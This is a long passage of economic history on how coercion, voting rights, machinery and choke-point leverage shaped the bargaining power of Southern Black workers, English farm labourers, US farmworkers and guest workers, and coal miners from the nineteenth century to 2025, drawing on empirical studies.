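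Jamaican peasants and planters both lost their representation. Olivier (2018) found that public investment on the island rose significantly afterwards, and argues that planters had manipulated such spending to influence wages.

### Contracts, debt and prison in the American South

Freed people in the United States got little land, because President Andrew Johnson gave former owners back most of the land the Union army had seized. But freed people refused to keep working in gangs, so many landowners had to settle for sharecropping. A family farmed part of the landlord's land under a one-year contract and kept a share of the crop, often half.

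In 1865 and 1866 the southern states passed "Black Codes" to keep Black workers in their jobs. Mississippi's code required Black people to have proof of employment every January. A court could fine anyone without work for vagrancy and hire him out to whoever paid the fine. The Union army and Congress blocked most of the codes, but similar laws returned after white Democrats regained control in the 1870s. Vagrancy laws made it dangerous to quit a job before finding another.

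Debt was another restraint. Sharecroppers had no income until the harvest, so they bought food on credit from the landlord or a merchant, at high interest and with the crop as security. If the crop did not cover the debt, the family had to work another year or slip away. Several states made it a crime to take an advance and then leave. The Supreme Court struck down Alabama's law in 1911 because it forced people to work off debts, but similar laws survived in Georgia and Florida until the 1940s.

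The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, allowed forced labour as punishment for a crime. Southern states leased prisoners, most of them Black, to mines, railways and plantations. The companies did not own the prisoners and could easily replace any who died, so they had less reason than slaveholders to keep them alive. Alabama was the last state to end the practice, in 1928. Leased convicts were a small part of the southern workforce, but the system made a vagrancy charge a much worse threat.

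### Fines for hiring another planter's worker

Planters could undo much of this by competing for workers, and after the war they complained constantly that neighbours were luring theirs away. In response, every former Confederate state except Tennessee made it a crime to hire a worker already under contract to someone else, an offence called "enticement". The rule descended from the English Statute of Labourers of 1351. In 1885 William Tarpley, an Alabama planter, hired a man who had walked out on a contract due to run until August. Tarpley said he had not known about the contract, but the state's highest court ruled that this was no defence.

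Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, used changes in the fines for enticement to measure the effects of these laws. A change in the wording of vagrancy laws might have made little difference, because sheriffs enforced those laws against Black people more or less as they pleased. Enticement cases usually set one white landowner against another, so courts were more likely to follow the letter of the law, and the defendants could afford to pay the fines.

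Part of the study traces 172 Black farm workers in Jefferson County, Arkansas, who told interviewers in the 1930s where they had worked in each earlier year. Naidu compared sharecroppers, whose yearly contracts the law covered, with other farm workers as the maximum fine changed. He calculated that doubling the fine from $126 to $252 cut the share of sharecroppers who moved in a given year from 17 to 12 per cent. His formula is logarithmic, so a stricter calculation gives 13 or 14 per cent. The effect stated in the abstract is much larger than either calculation gives.

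Naidu also compared farm wages across the southern states up to 1930. Doubling the fine lowered wages by only about 1 per cent, but most of these wages were paid to day labourers, whom the law rarely affected directly. In the 1940 census, the pay of Black farm workers rose less with age if they had lived under higher fines, as one would expect if fewer employers had made them offers.

The Arkansas evidence comes from a single county where the fine changed only twice, and it leaves out workers who had moved far away before the interviews. States may also have raised fines for reasons connected with wages, although Naidu's wage result held after he controlled for cotton prices and each state's trend. His estimates cover one law among many and show that it slowed movement without stopping it. That finding fits neither extreme in the older debate, in which Du Bois called the South "an armed camp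 for intimidating black folk" and Gavin Wright replied that it "was not a prison".

### The flood of 1927

In the spring of 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees, flooded about 27,000 square miles and drove more than 600,000 people from their homes. At Greenville, Mississippi, planters feared that Black workers who left would never return. The authorities sent the evacuation steamers away empty and kept thousands of workers in a camp on the levee, where armed guards controlled who could leave.

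Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared flooded counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry. Black people left the flooded counties immediately, and the Black population there stayed lower. Hornbeck and Naidu report that landowners resisted the departures. Over the following years, landowners in the flooded counties modernised their farms and used more capital than those in the dry counties. Hornbeck and Naidu suggest that cheap Black labour had been holding back development in the South.

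Before the flood, planters needed Black workers partly because their labour was so cheap that machinery was a poor investment. Once workers left, planters could switch to machinery. Leaving helped those who left, but planters who bought tractors depended less on the workers who stayed.

The comparison is persuasive because a county's labour relations did not affect whether it flooded. But the flood also drowned animals and destroyed buildings, and a landowner who has to re-equip a farm anyway may buy modern machinery even if all the workers stay. Relief money and new levees could also have encouraged investment.

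### Needed but without a vote

Black men in the South voted in large numbers from 1867, when Congress made their right to vote a condition of readmitting the former Confederate states. Around 2,000 of them held public office in the following decade. The governments they helped elect repealed the Black Codes and set up public schools. The vote also affected how much of the harvest a worker could keep. Some of these governments gave farm workers the first claim on the crop they had grown, but Democrats who later took over several of the states gave it to the landlord instead.

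Democrats regained power partly through violence and fraud, but many Black men kept voting into the 1890s. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 introduced a poll tax and required voters to read a passage of the constitution or explain it to the satisfaction of an official, who was almost always white. By 1908 every former Confederate state had a poll tax, and most had a literacy test. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896, 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904.

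These rules disfranchised millions of people, including some poor whites. Gray and Jenkins (2024) stress that voters, as well as politicians, had a part in this. However, popular approval was not always genuine. Alabama's 1901 constitution passed because mostly Black counties reported huge majorities for it, which historians regard as fraudulent.

Southern agriculture still needed Black workers. The cotton crop nearly doubled between 1890 and 1914, and they still grew a large part of it. But it was dangerous for them to use that importance to bargain. In November 1887 about 10,000 Louisiana cane workers, most of them Black, went on strike as the harvest began. Planters evicted strikers and brought in the militia, and white vigilantes in Thibodaux then killed at least 30 people. The survivors went back to work on the planters' terms.

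Scholars disagree about how much the new voting laws contributed to disenfranchisement beyond the effects of violence and fraud. The political scientist V. O. Key thought in 1949 that the laws mostly formalized a defeat that had already happened. The historian J. Morgan Kousser argued in a 1974 book, discussed in *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name*, that the laws themselves were essential.

Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012) partly supports Kousser. He compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where voting rules differed but soil and crops were usually similar. Poll taxes and literacy tests each reduced total turnout by 8 to 22 per cent. This figure includes white voters, so Black turnout probably fell by more.

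Disfranchisement also reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 per cent, with no significant change in white schools. A county with one teacher for every 50 Black children would be left with one for every 56 to 65. States that restricted voting were also passing segregation laws, which could account for part of the difference at the border. Landowners still wanted Black parents' labour, but those parents no longer had votes with which to protect their schools.

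### Leaving for places with a vote

Around nine in ten Black Americans lived in the South in 1910. The First World War then cut off immigration from Europe, and northern factories began to recruit Black southerners. About six million left the South in the Great Migration, between 1916 and 1970.

Southern officials tried to stop Black workers from leaving. Trudeau, in *Licensing Emigrant Agents and African American Migration*, describes the agents employers sent to recruit these workers from the 1860s onward. Many states required the agents to buy expensive licences and prosecuted those who did not. In the 1920s Time reported that a man in Greensboro, North Carolina, had been fined $500 for "secretly enticing" ten labourers to take a train to Pennsylvania. These measures had limited success because migrants did not need an agent once relatives in the North could write to them about jobs.

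Sharecroppers who moved to another plantation might get better terms, but those who moved to Chicago could also vote. In 1928 Chicago elected Oscar De Priest, the first Black member of Congress since 1901. By the 1940s Northern members of Congress had constituents who cared about the right to vote in Mississippi, and several large, closely divided states had enough Black voters to matter to both parties. President Harry Truman ordered an end to segregation in the armed forces in July 1948, and that November Black support helped him win Illinois, Ohio and California by narrow margins.

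These votes were not enough, since southern senators could block or weaken civil rights bills for decades by refusing to end debate. Progress also came through the courts. In 1944 lawyers from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) persuaded the Supreme Court to ban whites-only Democratic primaries, which had decided most southern elections because the party's candidates nearly always won. Black registration in the South rose from about 3 per cent of adults in 1940 to 29 per cent in 1960, mostly in the towns.

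In the countryside, landowners could still punish people who tried to register to vote. Fannie Lou Hamer had worked on a Mississippi plantation for 18 years when she applied to register in August 1962. The owner told her to withdraw the application or leave, and she left that night. Landowners now lost less by evicting workers, because machines were taking over the cotton harvest and fewer families were needed. Mechanisation probably also weakened planters' reasons for opposing Black voting, since cheap labour mattered less to them.

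Protests in southern towns supplied much of the pressure that finally overcame the resistance in Congress. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up most of the city's bus passengers, refused to ride for more than a year in 1955–56. In March 1965 television showed state troopers in Selma, Alabama, beating people marching for the vote. Lyndon Johnson had won the presidential election by a landslide four months earlier, and his party held large majorities in both houses. He signed the Voting Rights Act that August. It suspended literacy tests in most of the Deep South and let federal officials register voters where local officials refused.

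In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent in 1964 to 60 per cent in 1967. They had lacked the vote in the decades when planters most needed their labour, and regained it as that need was collapsing.

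## Farm labourers in England and the United States, 1830 to 2026

Landowners in the American South held on to Black farm workers with the help of vigilantes and racially discriminatory laws. English farm labourers in the nineteenth century faced much less coercion. They worked for wages, could leave the parish and grew most of the grain for the country's bread, but they were among the worst-paid workers in England and had no vote until 1884. Magistrates could jail a labourer for breaking a contract until 1875, and a poor family could usually claim relief only from its home parish. But nobody owned English labourers or hunted them down, so most of their weakness must have had other causes.

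### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Labourers earned up to half their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain out of its husk with a hand-held flail. A horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of about five. Farmers bought more of these machines after 1810, as they became cheaper and more reliable. By then population growth had left many villages with more labourers than work. Landowners had also enclosed much of the common land where families once kept a cow or a few sheep.

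From August 1830, labourers across southern and eastern England burned barns and haystacks, smashed machines and demanded higher wages. Many farmers received threatening letters signed by an invented "Captain Swing", who gave the riots their name. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, counted more than 3,000 incidents. They located threshing machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements and reading official farm surveys. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6 per cent in the rest.

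This comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, which was harder to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, although they had been no calmer before 1830. They estimated that each recorded machine led to more than six additional riots, which is probably too high because it implies more riots than took place. But even the bottom of the 95 per cent range, about three riots per machine, would account for roughly two-thirds of the riots.

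Labourers who could find other work had less reason to riot. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples.

Many farmers promised higher wages or put their machines away, at least temporarily. The government sent in troops, and the courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia as convicts. In the 2017 draft of the same paper, Caprettini and Voth reported that farmers in the riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades. The published article does not repeat this finding, so the finding is weak evidence that the rioters delayed their replacement by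 machines.

### Who gained the vote in 1832

The riots also affected national politics. In March 1831 the Whig government's bill to reform Parliament survived a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that became a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They found that the Whigs and their Radical allies gained more seats in places with more riots nearby.

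The reformers' average share of seats across England rose from 43 per cent in 1830 to 57 per cent in 1831. The riots account for about half of this rise in the simplest estimates and all of it in others. One of the larger estimates is based on travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the unrest began before spreading along the roads. Places near Kent might have turned to the Whigs for other reasons, but the riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them took place.

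Members of Parliament seem to have been less easily frightened than voters. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck found that rural violence had no influence on the vote of March 1831, but that peaceful campaigning for reform played an important part.

The election result fits the theory that elites share power to prevent revolution, but the elites did not share it with the rioters. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men in towns who occupied property worth £10 a year, and to tenants in the counties who paid at least £50 a year in rent. Many farmers could afford that rent but no farm labourer could, so the riots helped to give the vote to some of the farmers whose barns the labourers had burned. The Act increased the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent.

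The new Parliament did little for labourers. In 1834 it passed a poor law intended to end relief outside the workhouse for able-bodied people, which made it riskier to refuse a low wage. The same year, a court sentenced six labourers from Tolpuddle, in Dorset, to transportation for swearing a secret oath when they formed a union.

### Arch's union and the vote of 1884

Farm labourers in England had no national union until 1872. That February, men from Wellesbourne in Warwickshire asked Joseph Arch, a hedge-cutter and Methodist preacher, to speak to them about forming one. The National Agricultural Labourers' Union followed in May, and by early 1874 it had about 86,000 members, roughly one in ten of England's farm labourers. It won rises of a shilling or more a week in many places where men had earned 12 or 13 shillings.

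Arch's union began at a good time, because railways and northern factories were hiring and Parliament had given unions firmer legal protection in 1871. The union paid members' fares to industrial towns and helped others emigrate to Canada and New Zealand. Those who left got better jobs, and those who stayed faced less competition for work, much as the holders of right-hand gloves gain when some of them stay out of the market.

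In early 1874 labourers around Exning in Suffolk asked for 14 shillings a week instead of 13. Local farmers responded by refusing to employ union members, and farmers across the eastern counties joined them. The lockout affected perhaps 10,000 workers at its height. Farmers got through the spring and summer with machines and non-union labour, while the union spent more than £20,000 supporting its members. The union stopped these payments at the end of July, just before the harvest, when labourers should have been hardest to replace. The farmers had timed the lockout well and, like the masters Adam Smith described, could hold out longer than their workers.

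By 1880 the union had only about 20,000 members. Cheap American grain was driving down prices, so farmers were employing fewer people and found it harder to raise wages. Labourers nevertheless gained the vote in 1884, when Parliament gave the counties the same voting rules that had enfranchised most male householders in the towns in 1867.

Arch had campaigned for farm labourers to get the vote, but they also had powerful allies. According to Aidt and Franck, leaders of the Liberal and Radical parties organised the protests of 1884 to put pressure on their own Whig colleagues. Liberals hoped that grateful labourers would vote for them in counties where landowners had long dominated elections. It was also much easier to argue that farm labourers should have the vote once town labourers had it.

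Voters in Norfolk sent Arch to Parliament in 1885, but farm labourers had no minimum wage until 1917, when German submarines threatened food imports and Britain needed to grow more grain. Parliament abolished the wage board that set it in 1921, and farm wages fell by more than a third within about two years. The first Labour government restored wage regulation in 1924. Labourers' votes probably helped bring it back, since their work was no more necessary in 1924 than in 1921.

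### Why American labour law left out farmworkers

In 1935 the United States Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, often called the Wagner Act. It gave workers a federal right to join unions and bargain collectively, and created a board to run union elections. It did not cover farmworkers or domestic servants.

The usual explanation is that President Franklin Roosevelt needed the votes of southern Democrats, who wanted to keep control of Black labour, including sharecroppers. Rader (2023), in *Delineating Agriculture and Industry*, accepts that southern Democrats mattered but traces the exclusion to 1933, when Congress passed separate recovery laws for farming and industry and included labour standards only in the industrial law. Farm organisations had argued for separate laws, partly because many farmers did not want labour standards to apply to their workers.

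The National Grange, the country's oldest farmers' organisation, repeated the argument in 1934, telling senators that farmers were even worse off than their labourers and that Congress should restore farm incomes first. The original bill had covered farmworkers, but the Senate committee removed them for "administrative reasons" that it did not explain. Congress relied on the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the largest group of unions, for advice on labour questions. The AFL mainly organised skilled workers and did not try to have farmworkers included.

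Rader doubts that the AFL could have defeated the southern Democrats even if it had tried. Farmworkers had few votes. Southern states had disfranchised most Black workers, many workers in the West were foreigners, and those who followed the harvest often did not stay anywhere long enough to register. Their most vocal supporter in the House, Vito Marcantonio, who represented a district in New York City, said he could not think of "a single solitary reason" to exclude them.

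Farmworkers had already gone on strike, notably in California's San Joaquin Valley in 1933 and Imperial Valley in 1934. *Challenging the New Deal's "Contemptible Neglect"* describes how, a few years later, a union from the rival Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) tried to organise them without the protection of federal law. The union soon had more success in canneries and packing plants, where many workers had federal protection and could ask the government for a union election, a right that fieldworkers lacked.

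### Braceros and the growers who lost them

In 1942 the United States and Mexico agreed to let American employers hire Mexican men on temporary contracts. These workers became known as braceros, from the Spanish word for arm. After the war nearly all of them worked on farms. At the programme's height almost half a million came each year, usually for six weeks to six months.

A bracero could stay only while he had a contract with an approved grower or growers' association. If he quit, he could not simply take a job at another farm and usually had to go home. A grower could also refuse to have him back the next season. Many braceros earned far more than they could in Mexico, so the threat of being sent home was serious even when conditions were bad. Growers were supposed to pay the local wage and could not legally use braceros to break strikes, but officials often enforced these rules weakly.

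Critics argued that the bracero programme held down the pay of American farmworkers. The Kennedy administration raised the required wage for braceros in 1962, and the programme ended on 31 December 1964. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether this helped American workers. They collected records of how many braceros had worked in each state. In six states, including California, Texas and Arkansas, Mexican workers had made up more than a fifth of hired seasonal farm labour in 1955. If the critics were right, wages should have risen fastest in those states after 1964.

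Wages in the six states rose no faster than elsewhere, and somewhat more slowly than in states that had never used braceros, though that last difference could easily have been chance. The number of American seasonal workers did not rise noticeably either. The model used by Clemens and colleagues predicts that, if growers had not changed their methods or crops, wages would have risen by about 12 per cent in a state where braceros had been 30 per cent of the workforce. Their results are statistically incompatible with an increase of that size.

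The economist Robert Kaestner argued in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms* (2020) that the data had serious problems. Clemens, Lewis and Postel replied in *Comment on Kaestner* (2020) that he had presented no evidence of higher wages either. Poor data can hide a real effect, so the study does not prove that the effect was zero. But other evidence shows how growers managed without braceros.

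A machine that roughly doubled the tomatoes each worker could harvest went on sale in the late 1950s, but few growers bought it at first. In California it picked less than 5 per cent of the tomatoes grown for processing in 1964 and about 95 per cent in 1968. Growers in Ohio, who had not lost braceros, did not adopt it so suddenly. In the states that had relied on braceros, tomato and cotton production fell only briefly. Production of most crops that still had to be picked by hand, such as lettuce and asparagus, fell further and for longer because growers planted less of them.

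### How a machine limits wages

A simplified example of a tomato farm shows why losing so many workers might not raise wages. Suppose picking an acre takes 100 hours of labour by hand, or 50 hours with a machine that costs $60 an acre.

| Hourly wage | Cost per acre by hand | Cost per acre with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $100 | $110 |
| $1.20 | $120 | $120 |
| $1.40 | $140 | $130 |

At a wage of $1.20 an hour, picking by hand and picking by machine cost growers the same. Suppose growers have 1,000 acres and enough workers for 100,000 hours, so they pick everything by hand. Then a quarter of the workers leave. Growers can use machines on 500 acres, which takes 25,000 hours, and pick the other 500 by hand in 50,000 hours. This harvests the whole crop in the 75,000 hours available, so growers still don't need to pay more than $1.20. If the remaining workers demand $1.40, growers will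 use machines on every acre and need only 50,000 hours.

The machine gives growers an alternative to their workers, as the two spare workers did for the landlord in the field with ten places. Wages can rise only until the machine becomes the cheaper choice, so workers who push for more may speed up their own replacement. Low wages might not have protected their jobs indefinitely either, because growers switch at a lower wage when machines get cheaper.

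Where no machine can replace workers, a labour shortage can raise pay but reduce total employment. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) summarises Donald Wise's doctoral study of winter melons in California. Wise estimated that the end of the Bracero programme raised wages by 67 per cent and made domestic employment two and a half times as high. But total employment fell by 22 per cent, and growers planted 26 per cent less land. Melons were a small part of farming, so melon workers' wages could rise sharply without visibly changing wages across a whole state.

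High labour costs can also encourage people to invent new machines. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, matched patents to crops and found that inventions increased sharply for crops that had lost more braceros, especially for labour-intensive tasks. Growers could manage without braceros, but changes in farm values suggest that the end of the programme still hurt farm owners.

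### The grape boycott and California's law of 1975

Growers still needed people to pick table grapes, and they could no longer bring in braceros when local workers struck. On 8 September 1965 Filipino workers led by Larry Itliong went on strike at vineyards around Delano, California. A mainly Mexican American organisation led by Cesar Chavez and Dolores Huerta joined them a week later, and the two groups merged in 1966 to form what became the United Farm Workers (UFW).

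The strike alone did not defeat the growers, who could replace pickers within days with workers from Mexico and other parts of California, and who continued to harvest. The union therefore turned to the people who bought the grapes, because growers could not easily find new customers before the fruit rotted. Volunteers picketed supermarkets across the United States and Canada, with support from churches, students and other unions.

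The UFW benefited from farmworkers' exclusion from the Wagner Act. In 1947 Congress had amended the act to bar most unions from pressing a shop to drop another company's goods. The ban did not apply to farmworkers, so the UFW could pressure supermarkets as well as growers. In July 1970 most of the Delano growers signed contracts that set pay at $1.80 an hour plus a bonus for each box, compared with about $1.20 an hour before the strike. After inflation, the hourly rate was about a fifth higher. The contracts also restricted pesticides and let the union decide which workers growers hired.

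When the contracts expired in 1973, most growers signed with the Teamsters, a rival union, without holding a vote among their workers. The UFW lost most of its members and returned to strikes and boycotts. In 1975 California's new governor, Jerry Brown, persuaded the legislature to pass the Agricultural Labor Relations Act. It gave the state's farmworkers a right to bargain and quick secret-ballot elections, so they could vote before the harvest ended and they moved on. Growers also wanted a law by then, because they hoped elections would replace the boycotts. The UFW won more than half of the elections in the first few months.

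The pickers had gained a new law, which few workers in this history managed, but they relied heavily on customers and politicians to get it and depended on the state to enforce it. George Deukmejian, who succeeded Brown in 1983, appointed officials much friendlier to growers. By then Chavez had driven out many of the union's best organisers. Growers were using more labour contractors and hiring more immigrants without papers, whom they could easily replace. The UFW had tens of thousands of members at its height, but fewer than 10,000 by the early 2020s, in a state with around 400,000 farm jobs.

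In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that let organisers enter farms to speak to workers. California responded the following year with a law that let workers form a union by signing cards, and the United Farm Workers used it to organise several farms. The state had already given farmworkers the same overtime rights as most other workers in 2016, according to PBS. Some growers then cut hours to avoid paying the higher rate. Federal law still gave farmworkers neither overtime pay nor a right to bargain collectively in 2025, according to *State-Based Approaches to Agricultural Labor Relations* (2025).

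### Essential workers, guest workers and raids

In March 2020 the US federal government listed farmworkers as essential to the country's critical infrastructure. Many growers gave their employees letters saying they were essential, to show to police who stopped them on the way to work. About four in ten crop workers had no legal right to work in the United States, so some who carried these letters knew that the government could deport them.

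The "essential" label allowed farmworkers to keep working during lockdowns but did not entitle them to higher pay. Non-supervisory farmworkers earned an average of $14.62 an hour in 2020, about 4.5 per cent more than in 2019 but around 60 per cent of what comparable workers outside farming earned. Congress excluded most unauthorised workers from its emergency payments, though farmworkers could later apply for a single grant of $600. In 2021 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let many unauthorised farmworkers become legal residents, but the Senate never voted on it.

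Growers increasingly hire guest workers with H-2A visas, which allow foreigners to do temporary farm work. Employers can request as many as they need, but must first look for American workers and give the guest workers free housing. Choices' *Trump Migration and Agriculture* reports that the government approved 275,000 H-2A jobs in the 2020 fiscal year and 385,000 in 2024, and expected the number to pass 400,000 soon after. Ten states employed 71 per cent of these workers in 2024, according to Choices' *Growth in H-2A Workers Employment in US Agriculture*.

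An H-2A worker who wants to change employers needs another approved employer to apply for them. A rule that took effect in January 2025 made this easier and gave workers who lost their jobs up to 60 days to find another. H-2A workers still cannot simply leave for a farm that offers more. They also cannot vote in the United States, and many hope the same employer will ask for them again the following year.

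The second Trump administration's immigration raids made farmworkers without papers more vulnerable. In June 2025 President Trump briefly paused raids on farms after growers complained, but his administration reversed this within days. The next month federal agents arrested more than 300 people in raids on two farm sites in southern California, and one worker died after falling from a greenhouse roof. Trump also suggested letting farmers vouch for their workers, which would have protected some people from deportation but made their right to stay depend on their employer's approval.

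Employers must pay H-2A workers at least the rate that the Department of Labor sets for each state. This minimum is meant to stop guest workers from driving down local wages. In October 2025 the department changed how it calculates the rate and warned that the loss of unauthorised workers threatened the food supply. According to *Potential Wage Bill Implications of the New AEWR Methodology for H-2A Workers* in Choices, the new system uses a different wage survey and has separate rates for entry-level and more skilled jobs. It also deducts an amount from H-2A workers' pay for housing and other benefits.

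If the entry-level rate is $16 an hour and the housing deduction is $2, an employer can pay an H-2A worker $14 but must offer an American $16 for the same job. The guest worker is not necessarily cheaper, because the employer has to pay for the housing and a state's minimum wage may require higher pay. But under the old system, growers had to provide free housing without cutting wages to cover it. The department estimated that the changes would save employers more than $2 billion a year in wages.

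## Industrial workers who did gain political power, 1870 to 1980

Serfs, slaves and farm labourers usually had several disadvantages at once, so their history alone cannot show which ones kept them weak. It helps to compare them with industrial workers whose labour was just as necessary but who did gain political power. Coal miners are the clearest case. In 1844 almost no British miners could vote, and magistrates could jail them for leaving their jobs. A century later Aneurin Bevan, a former miner, set up the National Health Service as a minister in a government that had just nationalised the mines.

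### Prison for breaking a contract

Under British master and servant law, a worker who left before his contract ended could get up to three months in prison, while an employer who broke the same contract owed only money. Employers in England and Wales brought about 10,000 prosecutions a year between the late 1850s and 1875.

Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, used changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal to identify when employers wanted more labour. In all three industries, employers prosecuted more workers for breach of contract at those times. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose more and responded more strongly to booms and slumps in counties that had seen more prosecutions.

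Naidu and Yuchtman's explanation is partly about insurance. Suppose that a mill can pay 24 shillings a week in good years and 16 in bad ones, and that both are equally common. A worker with no savings may prefer a steady 19 shillings to a wage that averages 20 but varies. But in a good year he could earn 5 shillings more at another mill, and if he leaves, his employer never recovers the extra 3 shillings paid in each bad year. The threat of prison keeps him there and makes the steady wage possible. This also explains why employers went to court most often in good years. The law may therefore have given some workers steadier pay, but it took away their option to leave when other mills paid most.

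The evidence for this is moderate. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the original tables but found that the results held in only half of their further checks. On average, the test statistics were 74 per cent as large as the originals. The results were sensitive to a comparison with prosecutions for other offences, which matters because a boom might have increased those prosecutions too.

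Workers had fought the law long before they could vote. The historian Christopher Frank describes a campaign by unions, a few radical solicitors and the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men. In 1844 they helped defeat a bill that would have extended magistrates' powers. In August 1867, after further union lobbying, Parliament limited prison to serious breaches of contract. That month it also gave the vote to most male householders in the towns, roughly doubling the electorate. The new voters could not vote until the following year, so the unions won this first concession without them.

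The new voters probably mattered more for full repeal. In 1872 a judge sentenced London gas workers to a year in prison over a strike, and unions asked candidates at the 1874 election where they stood on the labour laws. Voters elected two miners' leaders, Alexander Macdonald and Thomas Burt, and removed a Liberal government that had disappointed the unions. The Conservatives, who now had reason to compete for workers' votes, repealed the criminal penalties in 1875. They made an exception for gas and water workers because their work was essential. These workers could still go to prison if they broke their contracts knowing that people would lose their supply.

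### Why a coal strike could stop a country

Miners had a further advantage that most textile and farm workers lacked. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that the way people dug and moved coal helped workers win mass democracy. Wood and animal feed had come from fields and forests everywhere, so no group of workers could cut off the supply. By the 1840s, replacing Britain's coal with timber would have required forests twice the size of the country. The coal came from a few districts and travelled along a few railways, canals and docks, so workers at these points could interrupt the energy supply of whole cities.

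Miners were also used to making their own decisions. Usually two men worked a section of the seam together and decided where to cut and how much coal to leave standing to hold up the roof. Managers seldom saw them. According to Mitchell, many strikes began when miners defended this independence against machines, longer hours or more dangerous methods. A stoppage could then spread from the mines to railways, docks and ships. Factories without coal had to close even if their own workers wanted to carry on.

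Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for major industries, but frequent strikes are weak evidence of power. Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003), a history of labour unrest around the world, finds that textile workers had more major strike waves than car workers but won much less. Workers who can do serious damage may need to strike less often, because employers give way sooner.

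The choke points did not always help miners either. In 1844 north-east England supplied most of London's coal by sea, and tens of thousands of its miners went on strike for about four months. Mine owners evicted the strikers' families from company cottages, Lord Londonderry brought in replacements from his Irish estates, and the strike failed. The coal already moved along a narrow route and the miners already worked unsupervised, so miners' later success must also have depended on things that changed after 1844, including stronger unions and the vote.

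### What the large strikes won

Coal strikes in Germany in 1889 helped persuade the new Kaiser, Wilhelm II, to abandon his chancellor's hard line and support labour reforms. He called an international conference on working conditions, which opened in Berlin in March 1890. The day it opened, miners in England and Wales began a strike of 260,000 people, according to the New York Times. The German reforms did not make voting more equal. Men could already vote for the national parliament, but until 1918 Prussia, the largest German state, kept a system that favoured wealthy voters.

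Belgium is a better example of a strike that won the vote. In April 1893 about 200,000 workers, many of them miners, stopped work after parliament rejected votes for all men. Within a week parliament gave every man over 25 at least one vote, with extra votes for men who had property or more education. The electorate grew about tenfold. Workers struck again for equal votes in 1902 and 1913, probably in larger numbers, but got them only after the First World War.

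British miners used strikes and votes together. They lived close to one another, so after Parliament extended the vote in the counties in 1884 they could decide who won many mining seats. In March 1912 about a million miners went on strike for a national minimum wage. Within the month Parliament passed a minimum wage law for coal, but it left the amounts to local boards instead of setting the figures the union wanted. Farm labourers did not get a minimum wage law until 1917.

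Railwaymen and dockers could also interrupt trade. Silver notes that railway workers were often among the first to gain legal unions, but that governments tended to restrict their right to strike at the same time. In 1914 British miners, railwaymen and transport workers formed the Triple Alliance to coordinate their demands. The alliance failed its first serious test in 1921, when the railwaymen's and transport workers' unions refused to strike in support of the miners.

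In 1926 British mine owners locked out about a million miners who would not accept worse terms, and more than 1.5 million other workers went on strike to support them. The government had spent nine months building up coal stocks and organising lorries and volunteers. Union leaders called off the general strike after nine days, and the miners went back that autumn to longer hours and lower pay. All adult men had the vote by then, but they had elected a Conservative government with a large majority.

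Miners without political rights did worse. In 1946 some 70,000 Black gold miners in South Africa struck for higher pay. Gold was the country's main export, but police forced the strikers back underground within a week and killed at least nine. Many of the miners were migrants whom employers could send home, and almost no Black South African had an effective vote.

### How employers moved production and replaced workers

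Silver and her colleagues counted reports of labour unrest in the New York Times and The Times of London between 1870 and 1996. Transport workers accounted for 35 per cent of the reports that named an industry, manufacturing workers for 21 per cent and miners for 18 per cent. These shares partly reflect what interested readers in London and New York, for whom a dock strike that delayed British or American goods was more newsworthy than a strike in a distant factory. The counts are a more reliable guide to when large waves of unrest happened. The review *Beverly J Silver, Forces of Labor* reports that checks against other records for seven countries gave favourable results.

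Employers could respond to a strong workforce by reducing their dependence on it, as General Motors did in the car industry. At the end of 1936 a minority of workers occupied two of the company's body plants in Flint, Michigan, and early in 1937 they also seized the plant that made most of Chevrolet's engines. General Motors' output fell from 50,000 cars a month to 125 in the first week of February, and it soon recognised the union. The company then spread production to other places to depend less on Flint.

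| Share of car-industry unrest reports | 1930s and 1940s | 1970s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 75% | 15% | not given |
| North-western Europe | 23% | almost 50% | lower |
| Newly industrialising countries | not given | 3% | 40% |

Strikes spread to the countries where companies moved production. Companies invested in Brazil partly to escape strikes in Europe and the United States, but Brazilian car workers began a major strike wave in 1978 and joined the campaign for democracy. Moody emphasises in a review of the book that companies moved the conflict without the wealth that had helped them pay higher wages in rich countries. Relocation therefore weakened workers in the places companies left and gave workers in the new locations some of the same power, often on worse terms.

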